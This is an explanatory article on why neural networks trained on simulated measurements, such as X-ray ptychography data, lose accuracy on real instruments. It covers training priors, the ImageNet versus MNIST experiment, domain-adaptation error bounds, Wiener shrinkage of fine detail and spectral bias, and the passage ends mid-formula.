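# Why neural networks trained on synthetic data can fail on real measurements

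## Training a network on generated measurements

Many scientific instruments, such as lensless X-ray microscopes and medical scanners, record scattered X-rays or other signals that a computer must turn into an image. Working back from such a record to the object that produced it is an inverse problem, and researchers now often use a neural network to solve it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the function turns example inputs into outputs close to the desired ones. In *On the use of deep learning for phase recovery*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) date the first use of this method on an imaging inverse problem to 2016.

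Training needs examples, and in many laboratories the examples come from a simulation. Some vocabulary helps here. The object is the thing to recover, such as the specimen's image, and the measurement is what the instrument records of it. The forward model is the set of equations that turns the first into the second. Achddou, Gousseau and colleagues (2025), in *VibrantLeaves*, a study of photograph restoration, write the relation in its general form:

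y = Φ(x) + η

Here x is the object, Φ the forward model, η the noise and y the measurement. For a blurred photograph, x is the sharp scene and Φ is the blurring by the lens. Computing y from x is easy. Going back is hard, because blur and noise destroy information and several different objects may fit the same measurement. Training on generated data exploits the easy direction to prepare a network for the hard one:

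1. A program draws an object x at random. It may pick from a library of images or known structures, or it may use procedural generation, which makes objects by a random recipe such as overlapping shapes or filtered noise.
2. The program applies the forward model to get Φ(x), the record that a noiseless instrument would make.
3. It adds random noise of the kind the real detector produces.
4. After many repetitions there is a large set of pairs (y, x). The network receives each y, a loss function scores how far its output lies from x, and an optimisation routine changes the weights to bring the average score down.
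5. Researchers then fix the weights and feed in measurements from the real instrument.

The training distribution consists of the probabilities with which objects, instrument settings and noise occur in the first three steps. The procedure does not guarantee that the real measurements in the last step resemble anything in this distribution.

### Why laboratories generate their data

Networks are trained on generated measurements mainly because the right answer for a real object is seldom known. For example, nobody has a perfect image of the inside of a nanoparticle to compare with its X-ray measurements. According to Wang and colleagues, the usual workaround is to run a slow conventional algorithm on real measurements and treat the result, called a reference reconstruction, as the truth.

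In *Deep learning at the edge enables real-time streaming ptychographic imaging*, Babu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a network during live X-ray experiments. A supercomputer reconstructed each finished scan, and the team paired pieces of the reconstruction with the matching measurements to keep retraining the network as the experiment went on. The method worked, but they note that the accuracy of the conventional algorithm ultimately limits the accuracy of the network. The method also depends on the slow computation that the network should replace. Running 500 iterations on a scan of 963 images took about a minute, or 16 images a second, while the trained network could process about 14,000 images a second. In *Physics constrained unsupervised deep learning for rapid, high resolution scanning coherent diffraction*, Hoidn, Mishra and Mehta (2023) call the demand for large labelled datasets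 "experimentally burdensome".

Simulation removes the labelling problem because the program generates each measurement from a known object. It also saves money and instrument time. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) contrasts the low cost of generated data with measurements that may be expensive, slow or hazardous, and *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) says a good simulator can supply essentially unlimited data. The practice is widespread, and *SF-Flow* (2026) cites comparable pipelines in fluorescence microscopy and medical imaging.

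In *PtyRANNOSAUR*, an electron microscopy study, Loehr, Raja and colleagues (2026) simulated 64 million pairs of atomic images and electron measurements from 16,000 crystal structures in a public materials database. Training one network took about 64 hours on a single graphics processor. The network then reconstructed real microscope data in about five seconds, compared with 30 minutes for the iterative program they tested it against.

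However, generated data is unlimited only in quantity. A recipe that draws overlapping polygons will still produce only overlapping polygons after ten million examples.

### Frequency, contrast, amplitude and phase

Suppose a glass slide is ruled with parallel ink stripes, ten to the millimetre. Their spatial frequency is ten cycles per millimetre, and finer stripes would have a higher one. The Fourier transform splits any image into smooth waves of different spatial frequencies, and the power spectrum shows how much of the image's variation lies at each frequency. If the stripes shade smoothly from dark to light and back, the spectrum has a single peak at ten cycles per millimetre. If they have crisp edges, further peaks appear at multiples of ten. Removing these extra peaks leaves the stripes but blurs their edges, because sharp edges and fine detail are high-frequency content. Such content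 accounts for little of the total variation in ordinary photographs, where power falls off roughly as 1/|ν|^γ, with ν the spatial frequency and γ a positive constant. Achddou and colleagues build this regularity into their artificial textures.

Contrast is the difference in value between parts of an image. If clear glass passes a light wave at full strength, 1.0, and ink reduces it to 0.7, the contrast is 0.3. A reconstruction that puts every stripe in the right place but gives the ink a value of 0.85 has the correct structure but only half the correct contrast.

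The strength of the wave is its amplitude. If the ink is replaced with ridges of clear glass, the wave comes through at full strength everywhere but arrives slightly late behind each ridge. The phase is this delay, expressed as an angle within one cycle of the wave. Each point of the object has a complex value O = A·exp(iφ), which combines the amplitude A and the phase φ. Only differences in phase matter here, because delaying the whole wave equally doesn't change what a detector records.

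Detectors record intensity, the square of the amplitude, and lose the phase, so a direct record of the slide with transparent ridges would be nearly blank. This loss is serious in practice because most living cells are transparent, as Wang and colleagues point out, and in such specimens the phase carries most of the information.

### X-ray ptychography

Ptychography recovers both amplitude and phase, and it serves as the running example from here on. A focused beam, the probe, illuminates a small spot on the specimen, and a distant detector records the resulting diffraction pattern. The specimen then moves by less than the width of the beam, the detector records another pattern, and so on over the whole area. The probe P has an amplitude and a phase of its own at every point. The forward model takes two lines:

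ψ = O · P

I = |FT(ψ)|²

The first line gives the exit wave ψ, the wave as it leaves the specimen, as the point-by-point product of object and probe. Where the probe has amplitude 0.5 and the object 0.8, the exit wave has amplitude 0.4, and the two phases add. The second line describes how the wave travels to the detector. Over a long distance, the wave becomes its Fourier transform (FT), so each detector pixel collects one spatial frequency of the exit wave, and fine structure appears far from the centre. The detector records the squared magnitude of this transform, I.

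The pattern depends on the object only through its product with the probe, so the same specimen gives a different pattern under a different beam. A single pattern also doesn't determine the object. Hoidn and colleagues note that shifting an object, or inverting it through its centre, leaves the diffraction amplitude unchanged. The overlap between neighbouring spots resolves such ambiguities, because each patch of specimen must be consistent with several patterns. Conventional algorithms use this constraint by guessing an object, computing the patterns it would give, comparing them with the recorded ones and correcting the guess, often hundreds of times.

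### The PtychoPINN-torch data recipe

In *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks*, Vong, Henke and colleagues (2025) trained a network, PtychoPINN-torch, to do the same work in a single pass. The network takes diffraction patterns in overlapping groups of four and returns amplitude and phase images. The only difference from the pipeline above is that its loss compares diffraction patterns instead of objects. For the training data, the team combined invented objects with real beams.

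Vong and colleagues generated the objects mainly with a procedure called dead leaves, using code from *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021). That paper describes the procedure as placing simple shapes such as circles, triangles and squares at random until they cover the canvas. Later shapes hide parts of earlier ones, as fallen leaves do. Each shape has a random refractive index, which sets how much it weakens and delays the X-rays. Amplitudes lie between 0.7 and 1.0 and phases between −π and π, to imitate specimens that absorb little but shift the phase strongly. *Contrast-invariant deep ptychography neural networks* (2026), a later paper by the group, gives the lower amplitude limit of the 2025 recipe as 0.5. For comparison, they also trained networks on semi-transparent polygons, on blurred white noise and on simplex noise, a smooth random texture with little fine detail.

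The recipe takes its probes from real experiments, where conventional reconstruction recovers the probe along with the object. It multiplies the invented objects by these probes, so the simulated patterns include the asymmetries and irregularities of an actual beam, which an idealised formula would miss. The scan positions follow randomised versions of real scan paths.

To add noise, the program draws each pixel's photon count from a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counting independent random arrivals. The distribution's standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so a count with a mean of 100 photons typically varies by about 10, and one with a mean of 4 by about 2. The average total per pattern ranges from 10,000 to a million photons, which is an average of about 2 to 244 for each of the pattern's 64 × 64 pixels.

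The training set holds 28,000 patterns, 7,000 from each of four objects. The team chose this size because larger sets brought only marginal gains. Training ran for 40 passes through the data and took 20 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. The patterns are far from independent. Each object measures about 300 × 300 pixels, so its 7,000 scan positions lie less than four pixels apart on average, and neighbouring patterns share most of their content. The variety comes from the many shapes in each object and the range of photon counts.

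The procedure is easy enough to repeat for every experiment. Vong and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that generating the data requires only a probe, which a laboratory can take from earlier measurements or from one conventional reconstruction made during the run.

The 2025 team tested the networks on nine real datasets from four instruments. The Velociprobe and the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe are at the Advanced Photon Source in Illinois, Cosmic Imaging is at the Advanced Light Source in California, and X-ray Pump Probe is at the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser also in California.

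| Dataset | Specimen | Instrument | Patterns | Photons per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLY1 | Test pattern with background features | Velociprobe | 10,304 | 4.4 × 10⁵ |
| TP1 | Test pattern without background | Velociprobe | 1,443 | 1.8 × 10⁶ |
| TP2 | Test pattern with alignment markers | Velociprobe | 7,709 | 9.8 × 10⁵ |
| IC1 | Circuit board, close up | Velociprobe | 1,443 | 9.4 × 10⁵ |
| IC2 | Circuit board, large area | Velociprobe | 9,436 | 9.4 × 10⁵ |
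| NCM | Lithium nickel cobalt manganese oxide particles | Velociprobe | 2,466 | 2.5 × 10⁶ |
| W | Tungsten test pattern | Hard X-ray Nanoprobe | 25,921 | 9.6 × 10⁶ |
| LFP | Catalyst particle | Cosmic Imaging | 5,625 | not given |
| TP-LCLS | Test pattern with background | X-ray Pump Probe | 1,572 | 1.2 × 10⁷ |

None of these has an absolute ground truth, so the team compares the networks' outputs with reference reconstructions from 5,000 iterations of a conventional algorithm. That algorithm assumes a single, perfectly coherent probe and treats the recorded scan positions as exact.

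### Where generated and real data can differ

The synthetic-to-experimental gap is the difference between generated and real data, together with the loss of accuracy it causes. Other fields name and divide it differently. For object detection in photographs, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) divides it into differences in object appearance, environmental conditions, sensor characteristics, background complexity and scene composition. For measurements of the form y = Φ(x) + η, a simulation has to supply the objects x, the instrument Φ and the noise η, and it can get any of them wrong.

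The objects differ in shape and arrangement. Dead leaves fill the canvas from edge to edge, while the particles in the NCM data sit against a background. Their values also differ, because in a real specimen the material determines amplitude and phase together.

The two-line forward model assumes a known, steady probe, exact scan positions and a specimen thin enough to be described by one multiplication. Beams change when staff realign the optics. At the X-ray laser, the source fluctuated and the centre of the diffraction pattern moved during the measurement, which is partly why Vong and colleagues kept that dataset out of their main comparisons. Electrons scatter several times in a thick crystal, so Loehr and colleagues simulate the specimen slice by slice. They also vary its thickness, the focus and the blur of the electron source from one example to the next.

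Noise is the easiest part to simulate, but the match is still imperfect. Photon counts in the generated data stop at one million, and four of the eight real datasets with a stated photon count exceed that. The mismatch may be mild, since more photons mean relatively less noise and the network rescales the brightness of its inputs. Real detectors also have saturated pixels, which the team sets to zero before use, leaving blank spots that a Poisson draw would not produce.

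A mismatch in any of the three affects what training optimises. Training lowers the average loss over generated pairs. When the generated and real distributions differ, adding generated data to real data generally gives a biased estimate of the loss on the real population, according to *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* If the loss is squared error, the ideal output is the posterior mean, an average over all the objects that could have produced the measurement, and the training distribution determines the weights in that average. In microscopy, models trained only on synthetic images often fail to generalise to experimental ones, according to *Physics Informed Generative AI Enabling Labour Free Segmentation For Microscopy Analysis* (2026).

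A failed reconstruction may lack fine detail, have the wrong contrast or absolute values, or look nothing like the specimen. In the first two cases, the image can still look clean and plausible, so the error is hard to recognise when nobody knows the true object.

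## Why a network's answers reflect its training data

It takes only a short proof to show that squared error leads to the posterior mean. Let the object be a single number x, such as the amplitude at one pixel, and let c be the network's output for one particular measurement y. Many training pairs may share this measurement while their objects differ. Over those pairs, the average squared error is

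E[(c − x)² | y] = (c − m)² + Var(x | y), with m = E[x | y]

Here E[· | y] is the average over training pairs whose measurement is y, and Var(x | y) is the variance of their objects. The variance does not depend on c, and the other term is zero when c equals m, so m is the best possible output. A sufficiently flexible network can reach this optimum for every y, and the resulting function is the posterior mean. For an image, the same argument applies to each pixel. Adler and Öktem (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Inversion*, call this a well-known result and use it to train networks that estimate the average object and the variance around it.

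Bayes' rule shows where the generator enters:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The factor p(y | x) is the probability that object x gives measurement y, and it depends on the forward model and the noise. The factor p(x) is how often the generator makes x. Statisticians call p(x) the prior, because it describes what to expect before any measurement. Nobody has to write the prior down, because the generator's recipe defines it. For example, a recipe that draws only overlapping polygons gives every other object a prior probability of zero.

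*Uncertainty Prediction Neural Network (UpNet)* (2024), a study of satellite remote sensing, proves that a network trained with squared error converges to the posterior mean if the optimiser finds the best weights and the training set is large enough. Other losses give other summaries of the same posterior distribution, such as the median for absolute error.

The derivation does not apply to PtychoPINN-torch because its loss compares diffraction patterns. Any object that reproduces the pattern gives the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not require the network to output an average. The training distribution still matters because the network uses one set of weights for all the generated patterns, and training tunes those weights to the common ones.

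### A worked example with one value

Suppose the generator draws x from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The instrument records y = x + η, where the noise η is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The posterior mean then has an exact formula:

output = 0.5 + k · (y − 0.5)

k = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.5

The gain k is the share of the measurements' variance that comes from the objects. If a real specimen has a feature with a value of 0.9, its measurements average 0.9, but the outputs average 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Averaging the outputs from repeated measurements does not help, because the average converges on 0.7.

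The network is working as intended. About one training measurement in 430 is 0.9 or higher, and most of these come from objects with true values well below 0.9, raised by noise. Training objects that measure exactly 0.9 have an average true value of 0.7. For objects from the generator, pulling the measurement towards 0.5 halves the mean squared error, from 0.01 to 0.005. For the real feature, it raises the error to 0.0425, more than four times that of the raw measurement.

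With noise of 0.02 in both training and use, the result is much better:

k = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.96

The feature now comes out at about 0.88. The noise has to fall in the training data too, because the gain is fixed once training ends. A wider spread of training values would also raise the gain, but the network would then let more noise through.

The prior therefore matters most where the measurement carries the least information. In an image, the amount of information varies with spatial frequency. Applying the same formula at each frequency explains much of the loss of fine detail.

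*Phase-Retrieval with Incomplete Autocorrelations Using Deep Convolutional Autoencoders* (2023) examines an extreme loss of information. An autocorrelation describes how well an image matches shifted copies of itself, and it contains the same information as a diffraction pattern. The experimenters masked part of the autocorrelation, which removed almost all information about the number of digits in an image and their relative positions. A network trained on images of digits could still reconstruct many of the images, while conventional algorithms produced nothing meaningful. It also recovered a sample made of letters, although it had been trained on digits. In other cases it flipped a digit or the reconstruction failed completely. The paper warns that such a system can "easily hallucinate superficially plausible reconstructions very different from the ground truth".

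### From single values to images

For a finite training set, the posterior mean is an average of the training images, each weighted by the probability that it produced the measurement. With very little noise, this average reduces to the one training image whose simulated measurement fits best. A network that behaved this way would be useless on new specimens, but real networks do better.

A convolutional network, the standard type for images, computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of the input and applies the same rule everywhere. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the function that minimises squared error under these two restrictions. Each output pixel is a weighted average of pixels from all the training images, and the largest weights go to pixels whose surroundings look most like the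 neighbourhood in the measurement. The output is a patchwork of training patches, so a network trained on faces can build other pictures from fragments of faces.

The team compared this formula with three kinds of trained network on denoising, deblurring and filling in a masked square. Each network had about four million weights and trained on 10,000 small colour or greyscale images. The networks' outputs matched the formula's to about 25 decibels or better, which means they typically differed by at most 6% of the full brightness range. On magnetic resonance scans of knees made with a quarter of the usual data, they matched to at least 28.6 decibels, even for slices outside the training set. The three networks also gave nearly the same outputs, which suggests that the training images mattered more than the details of the architecture.

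The patchwork formula is not a posterior mean. For denoising, Nguyen and colleagues prove that in general no prior would produce it. Describing the generator as a prior is therefore exact for an ideal network but approximate for a convolutional one, which draws on the training data patch by patch. Their experiments also used linear forward models with Gaussian noise, whereas ptychography has a nonlinear forward model and non-Gaussian noise.

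### Beyond the range of the training data

The derivation does not determine the output for measurements that never occur in training. Suppose the generator draws values evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. A measurement of 0.9 lies 15 standard deviations above the highest training value, so no training set will contain one. One network might continue its response in a straight line and return something near 0.9, while another might level off at 0.6. If both give the same outputs for every training measurement, their training losses are identical.

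Real networks partly behave this way. Nguyen and colleagues found that their formula predicted the outputs better where training measurements were dense than where they were sparse. They also trained a network on faces and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The formula matched the network's outputs closely when the noise was strong and less closely, though still fairly well, when it was weak.

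More noise spreads the training measurements over a wider range. In the one-value example, about one in 430 training measurements is 0.9 or more when the noise is 0.1, but only about one in 23,000 when it is 0.02. The figure of 0.88 is correct for the ideal function, but an actual network would have few examples to learn it from.

### The ImageNet and MNIST experiment

Deng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between physical and content priors in deep learning*, ran an early and influential test of how training objects affect a network's answers. They used a simpler technique than ptychography, in which laser light passes through a transparent object, a camera some distance behind it records the intensity, and a network recovers the phase from that recording. They trained the same network design once on ImageNet, a large, varied set of photographs, and once on MNIST, a set of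 handwritten digits. In both cases they converted grey levels into phase delays of at most 0.1π and kept the physics the same, so only the objects differed.

To describe the difference in one number, they used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the fraction of an image's pixels that have grey level k. An image with a single grey level has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits. The ImageNet images averaged 7.19 bits, and the MNIST images, which are nearly black and white, averaged 1.07 bits. The team argued that a network trained on low-entropy images tends to reproduce their look, while one trained on high-entropy images has little to memorise and must learn the physics.

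They tested both networks on unseen images from each collection, circuit layouts, and photographs of faces. They scored each output by its Pearson correlation with the true phase, which equals 1 for a perfect match and is unaffected by errors in overall scale or offset.

| Test objects | Simulation, trained on ImageNet | Simulation, trained on MNIST | Optical bench, trained on ImageNet | Optical bench, trained on MNIST |
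|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.932 | 0.578 | 0.908 | 0.645 |
| MNIST | 0.964 | 0.9998 | 0.956 | 0.986 |
| Circuit layouts | 0.942 | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.736 |
| Faces | 0.969 | 0.758 | 0.951 | 0.805 |

The digit-trained network turned photographs and faces into sparse images with flat patches, much like digits. It did less damage to circuit layouts, which also consist of flat regions. Its narrow prior was an advantage on digits themselves, where its mean absolute error in simulation was 0.0008, compared with 0.006 for the network trained on photographs.

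On the bench, a programmable display imposed each image on the laser beam as a phase pattern, so the true object was known there too. The networks in this test trained on bench measurements, not simulated ones, so the result isolates the effect of the objects. It does not show how a network trained only on simulated data would perform on a real instrument.

Deng and colleagues trained with the negative of the Pearson correlation instead of squared error, so the posterior mean result does not apply exactly, but a similar one does. For a given measurement, the pattern with the highest expected correlation is a weighted average of the candidate objects after each is shifted to zero mean and scaled to the same overall contrast. The weights are again the posterior probabilities, with the prior set by the generator.

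### Testing whether the network learned the physics

A high correlation could come from a good guess about typical objects. Deng and colleagues therefore looked for the forward model itself in the networks' behaviour. When the phase delays are small, the forward model is nearly linear, and each spatial frequency ν of the object reaches the camera multiplied by a known factor:

T(ν) = 2 sin(πλzν²)

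Here λ is the wavelength and z is the distance to the camera. This factor is the transfer function, T(ν). To get a learned version, they took 100 test images, 25 from each of the four sets, and divided the measurement by the network's output at each frequency, leaving out the constant background. If the output were perfect, the ratio would equal T(ν).

For the network trained on ImageNet, the averaged ratio followed the theoretical curve well at low frequencies but deviated from it at high ones. For the network trained on MNIST, the fit was much worse, and some values were so extreme that the team cropped them from the plot. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the ratio depends only on the measurement and the output. Any network with accurate outputs will fit the curve well, whatever it does internally. The ratio mainly shows the frequencies at which the outputs are wrong.

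The star test is more informative. The object is a wheel of 50 light spokes alternating with 50 dark ones. The spokes get closer together towards the centre, so the spatial frequency rises. Wherever T(ν) changes sign, the recorded pattern shifts by half a period, and light spokes continue as dark ones. With red light of 633 nanometres and a distance of 150 millimetres, the formula gives one such break at 3.2 cycles per millimetre, and the camera recorded one at about 3.3. A network that only sharpened edges would leave the spokes broken. The network trained on ImageNet joined them correctly, although its training photographs looked nothing like the star. The network trained on MNIST failed. Even the successful reconstruction lacked fine detail near the centre.

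### Later tests of the entropy claim

Later work supports the practical advice to avoid narrow training sets, but it does not support entropy as the explanation. Entropy depends on how often each grey level occurs, not where, so shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys every shape in it but leaves its entropy unchanged. ImageNet and MNIST also differ in much more than entropy, including the density of detail, the range of shapes and the amount of empty background, so an experiment with only these two training sets cannot show which difference is responsible.

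*Deep learning phase recovery* (2024) repeated the comparison with a third training set, the Labelled Faces in the Wild photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet or on faces generally did better on all three sets than those trained on MNIST, which recovered the overall layout of photographs but missed their detail. Faces are a narrow subject, so the success of networks trained on them suggests that a training set needs rich local detail more than a wide range of subjects. This fits the patchwork account, in which performance depends on the stock of small patches.

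Training on random images can also work. *Self-supervised learning of hologram reconstruction using physics consistency* (2022) introduced GedankenNet, a network trained only on artificial random images that successfully reconstructed experimental holograms of lung tissue and Pap smears. The paper attributes this largely to how widely the training images varied in amplitude and phase, after comparing them with a version in which amplitude and phase were correlated.

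Muminov, Perry and colleagues (2021), in *Toward simple, generalizable neural networks with universal training for low-SWaP hybrid vision*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a very simple network with no hidden layers on 20,000 artificial images, using one of three kinds each time: random patterns, regular waves, or structured shapes with sharp edges and curves. They then tested it on digits, clothing and small photographs. The structured shapes generally gave the lowest error and the waves the highest. In noisy experiments, the network failed to learn from random patterns but produced reasonable approximations after training on the structured shapes. They concluded that "neither orthogonality nor randomness is ideal for training a neural network".

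Their structured images had lower entropy than the random ones, but by a different definition, based on how many elementary patterns are needed to build an image. That definition does reflect arrangement, so the result does not directly contradict the 2020 claim. Their plot of error against noise also changes the training images and the optical mask together, pairing random images with a random mask and structured images with a structured mask.

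In ptychography, the match between the training probe and the real one may matter more than the choice of training objects. Vong and colleagues found in 2025 that a close match improved results immediately, even on unfamiliar specimens, and they advise researchers to prioritize the probe over object diversity. Some of their networks trained on smooth simplex noise reconstructed features that the noise did not contain. Their 2026 paper describes a case where more randomness did harm, because drawing amplitude and phase independently produced combinations unlike those in real materials.

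### A bound on the real error

A theorem in learning theory limits how much worse a network can do on real data than on generated data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, with error defined as the fraction of wrong answers. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, it reads

ε_real(h) ≤ ε_syn(h) + ½ d + λ

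The classifier h belongs to some set H, such as all the functions that one network design can represent. The term ε_syn(h) is the classifier's error on generated data, which is easy to measure because the program generates the right answers along with the data.

The distance d compares generated and real data using only the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on generated data and at some rate on real data. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½ d. Unlike a general distance between probability distributions, d ignores differences that no classifier in H could respond to.

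The joint error λ is the smallest sum of generated and real error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both kinds of data, so training on generated data cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for real data. In an inverse problem, an incorrect forward model can make λ large, because the same measurement then corresponds to different objects in the simulation and in the laboratory.

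The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. On real data, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on generated data by at most ½ d. Their disagreement rate on generated data is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these three inequalities gives the bound.

The bound seldom predicts the actual error, mainly because d depends on the worst pair of classifiers. If some pair always agrees on generated data and always disagrees on real data, then ½ d is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) shows that this happens even in a simple example with straight-line classifiers. It adds that such bounds usually give no useful limit in practice and are often intractable to compute.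 *ODD* (2025), a paper on predicting accuracy, also notes that the divergence is hard to estimate, which makes it hard to get real performance from the theory.

Estimating the joint error is a separate problem because it takes labelled real data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of that data would not need to rely on the other source. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. They state that their plotted bounds are not meant as numerical estimates of the true error. The ordering was still informative, since more distant product types gave higher errors.

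*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the theory to numerical outputs, such as those in image reconstruction, but its main bound requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality. This means that the loss between two values can't exceed the sum of the losses between each of them and a third value. Absolute error meets this requirement, but squared error does not, because the squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. The paper also shows that the earlier bound can be needlessly loose. If H contains a single classifier with the same error e on both kinds of data, the earlier bound is 3e plus the distance term, while the new one is e plus the distance term.

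Rosenfeld and Garg get more useful numbers by bounding the error of one trained classifier instead of all of H. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the training data and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled real data. If even the critic disagrees little with the first classifier on the real data, the first classifier is probably accurate there. They must assume that the true labels differ from the first classifier's answers no more than the critic's answers do, and they stress that no bound is possible without some assumption.

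They tested the method on 11 image-classification benchmarks. Excluding a family of training methods that undermines the assumption, the main version of the bound held in about 99% of cases and was off by 15 percentage points on average. The best competing estimates were off by about 7 points but understated the error in at least 70% of cases. These figures concern wrong class labels, and there is no comparable guarantee for the pixel values of a reconstructed image.

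## Loss of high-frequency detail

The pull towards the average in the one-value example also acts on images, separately at each spatial frequency. Consider a sharp instrument, one that passes every frequency at full strength and only adds noise. Let S(ν) be the power of the training objects at spatial frequency ν, measured around the average training image, and let N(ν) be the power of the noise in the training data. If objects and noise follow normal distributions and the frequencies vary independently, the posterior mean multiplies the measurement's departure from the average image by

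gain(ν) = S(ν) / (S(ν) + N(ν))

This is the Wiener filter, a standard tool of signal processing. It is the earlier formula for k, with power in place of variance.

Wang and Pehlevan (2025) derive the same shrinkage for networks that remove noise from images in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*. They also show that what a linear network trained with squared error learns depends only on the mean and covariance of its training images, where covariance describes how pixels vary together. Such a network therefore learns the Wiener gain even if the images don't follow a normal distribution. Reconstruction networks and the forward model of ptychography are both nonlinear, so in ptychographic reconstruction the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

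Li and Barbastathis (2018), in *Spectral pre-modulation of training examples enhances the spatial resolution*, measured the power spectrum of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and found that power falls with frequency ν roughly as 1/ν². If the power is 100 at frequency 1, it is 1 at frequency 10 and 0.25 at frequency 20. With a noise power of 1 at every frequency, the filter's gains are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.2. The network therefore leaves coarse structure almost unchanged and removes most of the fine detail, which is the best treatment for photographs this noisy.

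### A worked example

A network trained on objects with little fine detail suppresses too much of the detail in a specimen that has more. Suppose the noise power is 1 and real specimens have a power of 4 at some high frequency. The right gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the training objects have a power of only 0.25 there, the network learns a gain of 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and the detail comes out at a fifth of its true amplitude.

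Overstating the noise has the same effect. If the objects have the correct power of 4 but the simulated noise has a power of 16, the gain is 4/20, again 0.2. For a gain g, the mean squared error on the real specimens at this frequency is

error = (1 − g)² · 4 + g² · 1

The first term is lost detail and the second is noise that gets through.

| Training data | Gain | Error on real specimens |
|---|---|---|
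| Correct objects and noise | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Objects too smooth (power 0.25) | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Noise overstated (power 16) | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| No network, raw measurement | 1 | 1.0 |

Either mistake makes the output worse than the raw measurement at this frequency. The two mistakes also produce identical outputs, so the laboratory cannot tell from a blurred reconstruction whether to change the objects or the noise in its training data.

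Too much fine detail in the training data does less harm than too little. Training objects with a power of 100 would give a gain of 0.99 and an error of 0.98, because nearly all the noise gets through but the detail survives. Excess detail can never raise the error above the noise power, which is 1 here, while too little can raise it to 4, the full power of the detail.

### Averaging over uncertain positions

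Fine detail can disappear even when the generator is right. Suppose a measurement shows that the specimen contains a bright line one pixel wide, with value 1 on a background of 0, but leaves five neighbouring positions equally likely. The posterior mean is a smear five pixels wide with a value of 0.2, which resembles none of the possible specimens. Its expected squared error, summed over the pixels, is 0.8. A sharp line drawn at one of the five positions has twice that error, 1.6, because it is correct one time in five and otherwise gets two pixels wrong.

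Absolute error does not help in this case. The smear and the sharp line both have an expected absolute error of 1.6, while a blank image has an error of only 1. A network trained to minimise absolute error would therefore leave the line out. Coarse features are affected much less, because a shift of a pixel or two hardly changes them.

*Low Photon Budget Phase Retrieval with Perceptual Loss Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Goy and colleagues, 2019) tests a loss meant to avoid this blurring. Instead of comparing the pixels of the output and the true image, it compares the features that the first layers of VGG16, a network trained to classify photographs, compute from each. At about one photon per pixel, a network trained with this loss showed vertical posts in one scene that a network trained on the Pearson correlation had blurred away completely. However, in low light it also added a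 grid with a period of four pixels that was not in the true images. The team's tests suggested that the grid came from VGG16, which responds unevenly to different spatial frequencies, but they could only conjecture about the exact mechanism.

The loss in PtychoPINN-torch penalises smeared lines, because they generally give different diffraction patterns from sharp ones. Vong and colleagues also trained a version of the network to match reference objects pixel by pixel, using absolute error. This version lost most of the fine detail on the nanoparticle data (NCM) and one of the test patterns (TP1). The result fits the averaging account, but the version differed in other ways too. It did not require overlapping patches to agree, and it trained on experimental data, while the versions in the comparison trained on synthetic data.

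### Spectral bias

Networks also tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, which is known as spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues described it in 2019, and according to *Spectral methods* (2026), a second group reported it at the same time under the name "F-Principle". The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describe one of the 2019 demonstrations, in which a network had to fit a curve made of ten sine waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, and according to the notes, this order holds whatever the amplitudes of the waves.

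*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that high-frequency errors often remain after the loss has levelled off. In images, fine detail accounts for so little of the total variation that getting it wrong barely changes the loss. Training that stops when the loss levels off, as PtychoPINN-torch's does after five passes without improvement, could therefore end before the network has learned the finest detail.

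These demonstrations do not carry over directly to image reconstruction. In the sine-wave test, frequency describes how fast the output changes as the input changes. A reconstruction network computes a function from a whole measurement to a whole image, and that function can be simple even when the image is full of fine detail. For example, a network that copies its input to its output computes a very simple function.

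*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that networks first learn the principal modes of their training data, the patterns along which the examples vary most. These are usually low frequencies, but in a toy dataset built around a higher frequency, the network learned frequencies near that one before the low ones.

Wang and Pehlevan work out the speed for a linear denoiser. The distance between the current gain for a pattern and its final value shrinks with training time τ as

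exp(−2ητ(λ + σ²))

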